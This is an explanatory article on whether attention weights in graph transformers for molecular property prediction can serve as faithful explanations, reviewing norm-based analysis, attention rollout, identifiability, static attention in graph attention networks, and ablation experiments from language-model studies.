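# Attention weights as explanations in graph transformers, and what the Gini coefficient shows about them

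## How graph transformers use attention, and what an explanation must do

A graph transformer is a neural network that uses self-attention to process a graph, such as a molecule represented as atoms joined by bonds. Each part of the graph receives information from other parts in proportion to weights that the network computes. Researchers use graph transformers to predict molecular properties that would otherwise require an experiment or a slow quantum-chemical calculation. Because every pair of atoms has a weight, the weights are easy to draw on a structural formula, and many papers offer such drawings as explanations of a prediction. Since at least 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything, a debate that began over language models.

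*Geometry-aware Transformer for molecular property prediction* (Kwak, Jo and colleagues, 2021) is a typical case. Kwak and colleagues trained a network, GeoT, on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules. One of its targets was the energy of the HOMO, the highest-energy molecular orbital that holds electrons, which GeoT predicted with a mean error below 0.03 electronvolts. They then picked an arbitrary atom in each of several molecules and shaded the other atoms according to the attention between them and the chosen atom. In some molecules the shading was darkest near the chosen atom. In others it spread evenly around an aromatic ring, and they took this even spread as a sign that the network had learned some chemistry. They also suggested that such maps could point chemists to unknown interactions.

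A chemist might conclude from the blue atoms that the network mixed their information most strongly into the marked atom, that changing them would shift the predicted energy most, or that the HOMO is located on them. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

### From molecule to attention weight

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In the usual graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Ethanol, with its hydrogens left out, has three nodes (the methyl carbon, the middle carbon and the oxygen) and two edges. Every node has a list of numbers called its feature vector, and edges may have one too. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) gives element, hybridisation state and formal charge as typical atom features, and bond type and aromaticity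 as typical bond features. Some models treat the bonds as the units that exchange information. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (Buterez, Janet and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, edge-set attention, in which two bonds are connected if they share an atom. For ethanol that gives two units, the C–C bond and the C–O bond, connected through the middle carbon.

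The most common form of self-attention is scaled dot-product attention. In the notation of Buterez, Janet and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the same paper, it is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

The network multiplies each node's current vector by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V stack these vectors, one row per node. The dot product of node i's query with node j's key, divided by √d, gives a score for the pair, where d is the length of a key. The mask M adds a number to each score. An entry of 0 leaves the score as it was, and a large negative entry removes the pair from the computation. Softmax then turns each row of final scores s into attention weights:

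aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The weights in a row are nonnegative and sum to 1, so node i receives a weighted average of all the value vectors. The queries and keys determine the weights.

An example with invented numbers shows how the mask works. Suppose the methyl carbon of ethanol has a score of 0 with itself, 1 with the middle carbon and 2 with the oxygen. Without a mask, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A mask that allows only the atom itself and its bonded neighbours removes the oxygen, and the remaining weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The middle carbon's weight has tripled, although its key, value and score have not changed. A softmax attention weight is a share of a total, so it depends on which other atoms are included. GeoT is unusual because Kwak and colleagues left out the softmax so that the scale of attention would not depend on the number of atoms. The blue shades in their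 pictures therefore do not represent shares.

### Heads, layers and the readout

A layer usually runs several attention computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, and the layer joins the heads' outputs into one vector per node. Layers are stacked, and every head in every layer produces its own attention matrix (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*). The larger version of Graphormer, an early graph transformer introduced in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021), has 12 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 384 attention matrices for a single molecule.

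Colouring a molecule by attention requires condensing these matrices, and there is no standard way to do it. Kwak and colleagues showed one query atom in one layer. Buterez and colleagues averaged over the heads of each layer. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) coloured each atom by the average attention it receives across all query atoms and heads, in the layer where attention is most concentrated on single atoms. These three procedures could produce quite different pictures from the same network.

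Attention is also only one part of a layer. In Graphormer the full update of a node's vector h is

h′ = MHA(LN(h)) + h

h″ = FFN(LN(h′)) + h′

where MHA stands for the attention heads together, LN for a normalisation step and FFN for a small feed-forward network that transforms each node separately. The terms "+ h" and "+ h′" are residual connections. They add the old vector to the new result, so an atom's own information passes to the next layer whatever the attention weights are. The attention matrix contains no trace of this route.

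After the last layer, a readout combines the node or edge vectors into one vector for the whole graph, from which the network computes its prediction. GeoT sums the atom vectors and applies a linear function. Graphormer adds an artificial node linked to every atom and uses that node's final vector. Edge-set attention uses attention again, with learned vectors as the queries. A coloured molecule can show the weights from either an attention readout or self-attention, but the readout assigns weights to individual nodes or edges as contributions to the whole graph, whereas self-attention assigns a weight to each pair.

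### Attention to neighbours and attention to all pairs

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a local form of attention for graphs, called masked attention, in which a node gathers information only from itself and its direct neighbours. A small neural network, rather than a dot product, computes the scores. Information crosses one bond per layer, so the oxygen in ethanol cannot affect the methyl carbon until the second layer. The paper already described its coefficients as the "importance" of one node's features to another and suggested that analysing them might help interpretability.

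A graph transformer may attend to all pairs of atoms, so the oxygen can reach the methyl carbon in one layer. El and colleagues treat the two families as one architecture with different masks. In their account, a graph attention network is a transformer whose attention weights are zero wherever the graph has no edge. (*When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025) notes that "graph transformer" can also mean one specific architecture from 2020; here it means the whole class.) Without a mask, plain self-attention contains no information about the bonds, so designers have to put it back. In Graphormer, Ying and colleagues added two terms to each attention score. One is a learned number that depends on how many bonds separate the two atoms, and the other comes from the features of the bonds along the shortest path between them.

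GraphGPS, which Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022) presented in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, instead runs global attention in parallel with message passing, in which nodes exchange information only along edges. Each layer adds the two results and passes the sum through a small network. Only the message-passing branch receives bond features. One atom can influence another through either branch, so anyone interpreting the attention weights sees only one of the two routes.

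GraphGPS has since become the standard backbone of the field, according to *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026). The paper also describes later designs that differ from it, including GRIT, which drops message passing and relies on learned encodings of relative position, and Exphormer, which uses sparse attention to scale to larger graphs. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a review, finds that hybrids of local and global branches still perform well and that graph transformers have a clear advantage on small graphs such as molecules. In a comparison by Buterez and colleagues, edge-set attention, which combines masked and unmasked layers, was the best model on 15 of 19 QM9 properties. On HOMO energy, one of the four exceptions, a message-passing network was slightly better. Local attention is also still used. Of the 30 toxicity models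 that Suárez-Barro and colleagues classified, eight use graph attention networks and about as many use some kind of transformer.

### What an explanation must do

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a prediction. For a molecule, there is one set of scores for the atoms and another for the bonds, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) uses this definition and includes attention weights among the methods that produce attributions, along with several gradient-based methods.

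Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a chemist who knows where a molecule's HOMO lies will find a picture that colours those atoms convincing, whether or not the network used them.

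Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-supplied labels of the right answer. They also reject the idea that attention is inherently interpretable, and say this claim needs testing like any other. An explanation always simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs. They therefore don't demand perfect faithfulness, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

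With these terms, the conclusions that the chemist might draw from a coloured molecule become three claims:

- The weighting claim: in a given layer and head, one atom received a certain share of the weight when another atom gathered information.
- The ranking claim: the atoms with the most attention have the largest effect on the prediction.
- The physical claim: the atoms with the most attention are the ones that give the molecule the property.

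The weighting claim needs no experiment, because the weights are part of the computation and anyone with the model can record them. The claim is also modest. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) observes that attention weights do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so it supplements them with integrated gradients, a method that gives each feature a positive or negative score.

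Authors often move from the weighting claim to the ranking claim without saying so. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) introduces attention as a mechanism that focuses on relevant information and disregards parts with little influence on the target property. *A Pre-trained Reaction Embedding Descriptor Capturing Bond Transformation Patterns* (2026) colours atoms by the weights of an attention readout and describes the result as "directly highlighting the most influential atoms". Influence is how the output changes when something else does, so the evidence has to come from ablation, which means removing an atom, or the attention to it, and measuring the effect. But these tests treat the contributions of different parts as independent, which is doubtful in a molecule, where removing one atom can alter the electronic character of its neighbours.

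Bismuth ran a test of this kind on ZINC, a benchmark of molecules with about 23 atoms each. He removed all attention to the most-attended atom and compared the resulting error with the error from doing the same to a random atom. In GRIT the error was about twice as large (a ratio of 2.06, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.79). In GraphGPS the ratio was 1.01, so the most-attended atom mattered no more than a random one. Message passing could carry the atom's information by another route, but the ratio was still only 1.11 in a version of GraphGPS without it. GraphGPS also concentrates its attention on single atoms much more often than GRIT does, so its attention pictures are more striking even though they reveal less about the prediction.

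The physical claim requires a comparison with something outside the model. For the HOMO, the natural reference is the orbital population, the share of the orbital's electron density on each atom. Other properties need other references. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) compares the typical attention distance in a model of molecular energies and forces with the ranges of two physical couplings. The attention distance is close to the short-range reference in the early layers and follows the long-range electrostatic one in the later layers. In *Charge density-supervised real-space representations for atomistic energy prediction* (2026), however, the attention of an energy model does not simply follow the charge density that the same model predicts.

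Even close agreement does not settle the ranking claim, because a network can give high weights to the physically relevant atoms and still base its prediction on something correlated with them. El and colleagues found that different graph transformers reached similar accuracy with distinct patterns of information flow. Their tasks involved web pages, not molecules, but the result is a reason not to infer from an accurate prediction that the attention behind it follows the true mechanism. In the most detailed study of attention and the HOMO so far, Buterez and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to measure how concentrated their HOMO model's attention is in each layer. They also compared the most heavily weighted bonds with calculated orbitals. Neither analysis changes the molecule or the weights, so neither can establish that the predicted energy depended on those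 bonds.

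## What an attention weight can and cannot show in principle

The ranking claim, that the most-attended atoms matter most to the prediction, can fail for reasons that follow from the arithmetic of an attention layer. Researchers found most of these reasons by studying language models, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of atoms, but the equations are the same. They have also proposed corrections, nearly all of which use information that is not in the attention matrix.

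### A large weight on a small vector

An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector before it adds the results together. Suppose an atom attends to three atoms, A, B and C, and that each value is a single number:

| Atom | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.37. Atom A receives 70% of the attention, so a picture of the weights would show it as the darkest atom, but it contributes least. Without A's contribution the output would fall to 0.30, and without B's it would fall to −0.03.

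In a real head the values are vectors, and another learned matrix transforms them on the way out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the whole operation as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

where the x are the input vectors, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and Wⱽ, bⱽ and Wᴼ are learned. Their norm-based analysis ranks the inputs by the length of aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) instead of by aᵢⱼ alone. In the example the lengths are 0.40 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.07 for A.

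Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 text samples from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives this token very large weights, but that changing those weights does not affect its predictions. This is because the separator's largest weights tended to fall on its shortest vectors, so the token contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Because the weights sum to 1, a head cannot give every input a low weight, but its output can still be close to zero if most of the weight falls on an input with a short vector. The same mechanism would produce the pattern that Bismuth found in GraphGPS, where the most-attended atom mattered no more than a random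 one, although other mechanisms could do so too.

Accounting for vector length only partly solves the problem, because length ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may not use the direction a long vector points in. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the value side of a head "the opaque half". Anyone can plot which positions a head draws on, but the vector it moves from them need not correspond to anything a person could name.

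### Weights without a sign

Softmax produces only positive weights, so a weight cannot show whether an atom raises or lowers the output. In the example, atom C lowers the output, but neither its weight of 0.1 nor its length of 0.10 shows this. The direction matters for a property such as HOMO energy, which electron-donating groups generally raise and electron-withdrawing groups generally lower. An attention picture could colour a donating group and a withdrawing group equally dark.

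If a network applied a linear function directly to a head's output, every term in the sum would have a definite sign. Most models have nonlinear layers between the head and the prediction, so whether an atom's contribution raises or lowers the prediction can depend on the rest of the molecule. Researchers who want to know the direction of the effect therefore work from the prediction. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* uses integrated gradients and also masks a whole functional group to measure how the output changes.

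### Mixing across layers

In the first layer, an atom's vector describes that atom. That layer mixes information between atoms, so a second-layer weight on the middle carbon of ethanol is a weight on a vector that may also contain information about the oxygen. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to each later vector in BERT. A token's contribution to its own vector fell steadily with depth but typically remained the largest. It is therefore reasonable to label a late-layer vector with its original token or atom, but the label omits the information mixed in from others.

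Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. Let V be the matrix of node vectors entering a layer and W the attention matrix, averaged over heads. If the values are simply the node vectors themselves, a layer with a residual connection computes

V′ = V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the old vector that each node keeps. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them to get A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers:

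R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁

The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of node i's final vector comes from input j. As an example, take ethanol with two layers of masked attention and these invented weights:

| Layer and receiving atom | Methyl carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, methyl carbon | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, middle carbon | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, oxygen | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
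| Layer 2, methyl carbon | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Adding the identity and halving turns the three rows of layer 1 into (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The methyl carbon's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0). Its rollout is

0.6 × (0.7, 0.3, 0) + 0.4 × (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) + 0 × (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.46, 0.42, 0.12)

The oxygen now has a score of 0.12, although the methyl carbon never attends to it. That score comes from a single path. The middle carbon takes 0.3 from the oxygen in layer 1 and the methyl carbon takes 0.4 from the middle carbon in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the method as multiplying along each path and summing over the paths. GAtt, a method for graph attention networks, also follows attention along such paths.

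Without the identity term, the same weights give (0.24, 0.28, 0.48), and the oxygen moves from last place to first. Yet the equal split between the old vector and attention is a convention. In a trained network, the old vector may be much longer or much shorter than what attention adds to it.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the sign of each contribution, the differences between heads and the feed-forward networks. In a hybrid such as GraphGPS, it also omits the message-passing branch. It does not depend on which output the user wants to explain, so a network that predicts several properties from the same final vectors gets one map for all of them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this problem by combining relevance scores with gradients, which gives a separate map for each predicted class.

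Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. In the last layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Rollout did not keep this advantage on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model. Its correlation with input gradients there was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. On the verb task, rollout's correlation with input gradients had been as high as 0.54. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on simplifying assumptions.

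Researchers still use rollout on molecules. In *BiScale-GTR*, Yang and Daescu (2026) divide a molecule into recurring fragments, encode the atoms with a message-passing network, and pass one vector per fragment to a six-layer transformer. An extra token collects information for the whole molecule, and its row of the rollout matrix contains the fragment scores. To test these scores, Yang and Daescu removed the three highest-scoring fragments and, separately, the three lowest-scoring ones, and measured the loss in ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of the classes scores 100.

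| Dataset | Loss without top three | Loss without bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Tox21 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| BACE | 29.8 | 11.2 |
| BBBP | 37.9 | 10.0 |

The top fragments mattered far more on all four datasets, which is evidence for the ranking claim. It does not show that rollout ranks fragments better than raw attention would, or better than fragment size would, given that removing a large fragment removes more of the molecule. The model normally scores about 74 on BBBP, so a loss of 37.9 leaves it near 36. A model that had only lost information would fall to about 50, the score for guessing, so part of the loss may come from giving the model truncated molecules unlike those it learned from.

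Yang and Daescu colour the fragments in their pictures by rank. The lowest-scoring fragment in each molecule gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the rest are evenly spaced between them, so a molecule with nearly equal scores looks just like one where a single fragment scores far above the others. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* also transforms its attention scores to increase the contrast before drawing them.

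Depth creates a further difficulty because multiplying many matrices of this kind tends to make the rows of the product alike. This effect, called contraction, makes the maps for different atoms of a molecule converge. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data, finds that contraction strengthens with depth in all its trained models. The paper uses rollout to describe how attention spreads through the layers and states that it does not explain predictions.

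### Different weights, same output

In the earlier example, atoms A, B and C had values 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave an output of 0.37. The weights 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48 also sum to 1, and they give the same output, 0.01 + 0.84 − 0.48 = 0.37. This reverses the ranking of the atoms by weight, but later layers receive the same output. Brunner and colleagues call such weights not identifiable, because the head's output does not determine them. The atoms' contributions also differ between the two sets of weights, so norm-based analysis does not remove the ambiguity.

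Brunner and colleagues worked out when such alternatives must exist. A head's output is AT, where A is the attention matrix and T has one row for each of the n inputs. Each row of T is a linear function of a value vector with d numbers, so at most d rows are linearly independent. If n is greater than d, certain changes to the weights therefore leave the output unchanged. These changes form the null space of T, which has at least n − d dimensions. The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes one dimension, and they must not be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. Alternatives therefore exist whenever n exceeds d + 1.

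In BERT d is 64, and many texts are longer than 64 tokens. Small molecules often fall below the threshold. The version of QM9 used in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) has 18 atoms per molecule on average, so a typical molecule meets the condition only if the head has 16 dimensions or fewer. The heads in BiScale-GTR have 32 dimensions, and its transformer attends to fragments, which are fewer than atoms. Masked attention gives each atom only a few inputs, so the condition almost never holds. Long peptides can easily meet it under global attention.

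Symmetry can produce the same ambiguity in a molecule of any size. The six carbons of benzene are equivalent, and if the network gives them identical vectors, their value vectors are identical too. A head's output then depends only on the total weight on the six carbons, so any division of that weight among them gives the same output.

To fix this, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that lies in the null space. For A, B and C it gives about 0.01, 0.15 and −0.07, which matches the order and signs of the original contributions. In BERT, effective attention removes the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based result. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose weights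 again form a probability distribution.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the problem by counting an alternative set of weights only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it. This restricts the alternatives substantially, because with the keys fixed, a query of d numbers cannot generate every possible row of weights once there are more than d + 1 inputs. Non-identifiability also does not affect the weighting claim. It concerns different weights that give exactly the same output within one head, whereas research on adversarial attention looks for very different weights that barely change the final prediction.

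### Static attention in graph attention networks

The original graph attention network has a limitation of its own. Brody and colleagues started from its scoring rule. For node i attending to neighbour j, the score is

e(hᵢ, hⱼ) = LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀWhᵢ + a₂ᵀWhⱼ)

where h is a node's vector, and a₁, a₂ and W are learned. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. The first term depends only on the attending node and is the same for all its neighbours. The second depends only on the neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest second term always gets the largest weight, whichever node is attending. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

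The attending node can still change how concentrated the weights are. Suppose two neighbours have second terms of −1 and 1, and that LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. An attending node whose first term is 2 produces scores of 1 and 3, and weights of 0.12 and 0.88. One whose first term is −3 produces scores of −0.8 and −0.4, and weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The second neighbour gets the larger weight in both cases, but the weights are much more concentrated in the first case.

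A high weight in such a head therefore reflects a general property of the neighbour and is not evidence that the neighbour is especially relevant to the atom attending to it. Different heads can rank atoms differently, but each head's ranking applies to the whole graph.

Brody and colleagues built a lookup task to show this limitation. Each query node has a letter and must find the number attached to the key node with the same letter, so every query needs a different key. A single-head graph attention network could not fit even the training data. Their corrected version, GATv2, applies a₁ and a₂ after the nonlinearity instead of before, so the ranking can depend on both nodes. It solved the task perfectly with up to 100 keys.

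The difference was smaller on molecules. Across 13 QM9 properties, GATv2 had 11.5% less error than the original network when both used eight heads. Two networks without attention also had slightly less error than the original, by 1.5% and 2.3%. The original network's learned weights evidently added little to accuracy on this dataset, which is a reason to doubt that they identify the atoms that matter.

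Dot-product attention mostly avoids the problem. Brody and colleagues proved that it can select any key for any query if the node vectors are linearly independent. This requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are nodes, which is easy to arrange for small molecules. When the vectors are dependent, some nodes may be impossible to select. For example, if one node's vector lies halfway between two others, its score is the average of theirs, so it can never be the highest. Brody and colleagues do not expect this limitation to do much harm in practice.

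### When attention can separate useful edges from useless ones

Even when a scoring rule can express the right ranking, its inputs may not contain enough information to determine it. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, using random graphs whose useful edges are known. Each node belongs to one of two classes, and its features are normally distributed with standard deviation σ around its class's centre, +μ or −μ. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and q if they are not. The network has to recover the classes. When p is larger than q, the useful edges are those within a class, because averaging over them strengthens the signal.

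If the centres are far apart compared with σ√(log n), where n is the number of nodes, attention can pick out the edges that join nodes of the same class. Fountoulakis and colleagues constructed a two-layer scoring function that, in large graphs, almost always gives every same-class neighbour a weight of about 2/(np) and the other neighbours almost nothing. But the task does not need edges in this regime, because a linear classifier that ignores the graph also gets every node right.

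The original graph attention network cannot reliably identify useful edges. Whether an edge is useful depends on whether its two nodes match, but the network scores an edge by adding one term for each node, and that sum cannot represent whether they match.

When the centres are closer together, no attention mechanism that scores an edge from the features of its two nodes can separate all the edges. If each centre is σ from zero, every such mechanism misclassifies at least 5% of the edges between classes. Fountoulakis and colleagues also proved that in the original network, when the centres are within a fixed multiple of σ, nearly every node gives at least 90% of its neighbours in each class weights of the same order as an equal share. In their simulations with 1,000 nodes, the weights clustered around an equal share. Near-uniform attention may therefore mean that the features are too noisy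 to tell the neighbours apart, even though some neighbours are much more useful than others.

Attention still has one advantage when the edges are uninformative. A network can weight each node itself so heavily that it practically ignores the graph, and it then classifies as well as the best classifier that uses features alone. When the centres are well separated, this pattern and the pattern that keeps all same-class neighbours both classify every node correctly, so very different attention maps can accompany perfect accuracy.

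These theorems are about classifying nodes, whereas a molecular model usually predicts one value for a whole graph. Several of the proofs also require the average number of neighbours to exceed (log n)², where n is the number of nodes. This threshold is about 48 for 1,000 nodes, and atoms rarely have more than four neighbours. Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs but have not proved them. For molecules, the theorems are therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are.

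### What a single head does

A correct account of one weight on one input may still misrepresent the head that produced it. The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models and may not transfer to graph transformers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that researchers at the AI company Anthropic built to study attention heads over a wide range of text. They used it mainly on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's models.

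Earlier work had explained one head as helping to compute the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues examined a broader sample and found that the head also linked the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. They call such a head polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. When linking the parts of a year, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that the attention patterns did not reveal. If heads in molecular models are similar, a pattern seen in a few molecules could be a poor guide to the same head's behaviour in others.

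Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, so that no single head shows them clearly, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. A head's score is also hard to interpret because it can combine as many interactions between query and key as the head has dimensions, and researchers have little experience with anything that complex. More basically, nobody yet knows what the natural units of attention look like, and researchers use individual heads as a stand-in.

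Their clearest example of mixing comes from a text about a trip to Zambia. One head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

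## Experiments on attention in language models

The dispute over attention began in 2019 with text classifiers that were much simpler than a transformer. Most of them used a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates a vector after each one. The BiLSTM, a common type, processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. A single attention layer then gave each word one weight, and a simple function of the weighted average of the vectors produced the prediction. Because each word had only one weight, researchers could colour the words of a text by weight without first averaging over heads or layers.

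### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights produce different predictions. They expected both to be true if attention weights explain predictions. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

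For the first property, they compared attention with two measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Kendall's τ compares the rankings over all pairs of words. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half, so a τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

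| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Words encoded separately, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| bAbI 2 (questions that need two facts) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

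The ranges cover the two predicted classes. The last column comes from a simpler model that encodes each word without its neighbours. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in that model, which suggests that mixing information between words caused much of the disagreement in the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ. However, gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by about 0.2 on average, so irrelevant words are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Leave-one-out is a form of ablation, so its low correlation with attention is direct evidence against the ranking claim for these models.

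Jain and Wallace tested the second property by shuffling each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and recording the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the attention map highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of only 0.006.

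They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but barely change the output. For text classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they put their weight on entirely different words. The divergence often came close to this maximum. For the film review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same score.

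The output layer makes such weights easy to find. For two classes, the score is

ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ)

where αₜ is the weight of word t, sₜ is the result of applying the output layer's linear function to that word's vector, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Any weights with the same average of the s values give exactly the same score. A text of n words has n weights, and they have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to 1 and preserve the average. If the weights are all positive, this leaves n − 2 dimensions in which they can vary. An IMDb review has 179 words on average. Identifiability, by comparison, concerns weights that leave the head's entire output vector unchanged, which is a stricter condition.

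Jain and Wallace grouped the texts by their largest attention weight to see whether very large weights were harder to replace. As the largest weight grew, the adversarial weights tended to differ less from the original ones, but the trend was weak. Every dataset contained many texts in which one word had a high weight and a very different set of weights gave nearly the same output. Shuffling the weights also had little effect on the output for many texts with a large maximum weight. In these models, concentrated attention was therefore not a reliable sign that the prediction depended on the most-attended word.

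An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 and an s value of −5, and another has a weight of 0.1 and an s value of −1. The average is −4.6, which gives a score of 0.01. If a third word has an s value of −4.6, all the attention can move to that word without changing the score. If all the other words have s values near 0, moving the attention to them raises the score to about 0.5. The effect of moving attention therefore depends on whether other words could supply the same evidence, which the weights do not show.

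The exception in the experiments fits this account. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention substantially changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of diabetes, so no other words can replace them.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

At about the same time, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) addressed the narrower question of whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever information they contain. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final classifier again. Their models assigned questions to topics or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

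In their first experiment, they removed one weight at a time from recurrent models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 8 to 12% of test cases, depending on the dataset, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in fewer than 3%. In 84 to 90%, neither removal changed the class, although these models usually weighted ten or fewer sentences.

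Redundancy explains part of this result. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic, so removing one does not change the prediction even if the model used it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared four orders: from the largest weight down, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. If an order ranks the weights well by importance, few removals should be enough to change the predicted class.

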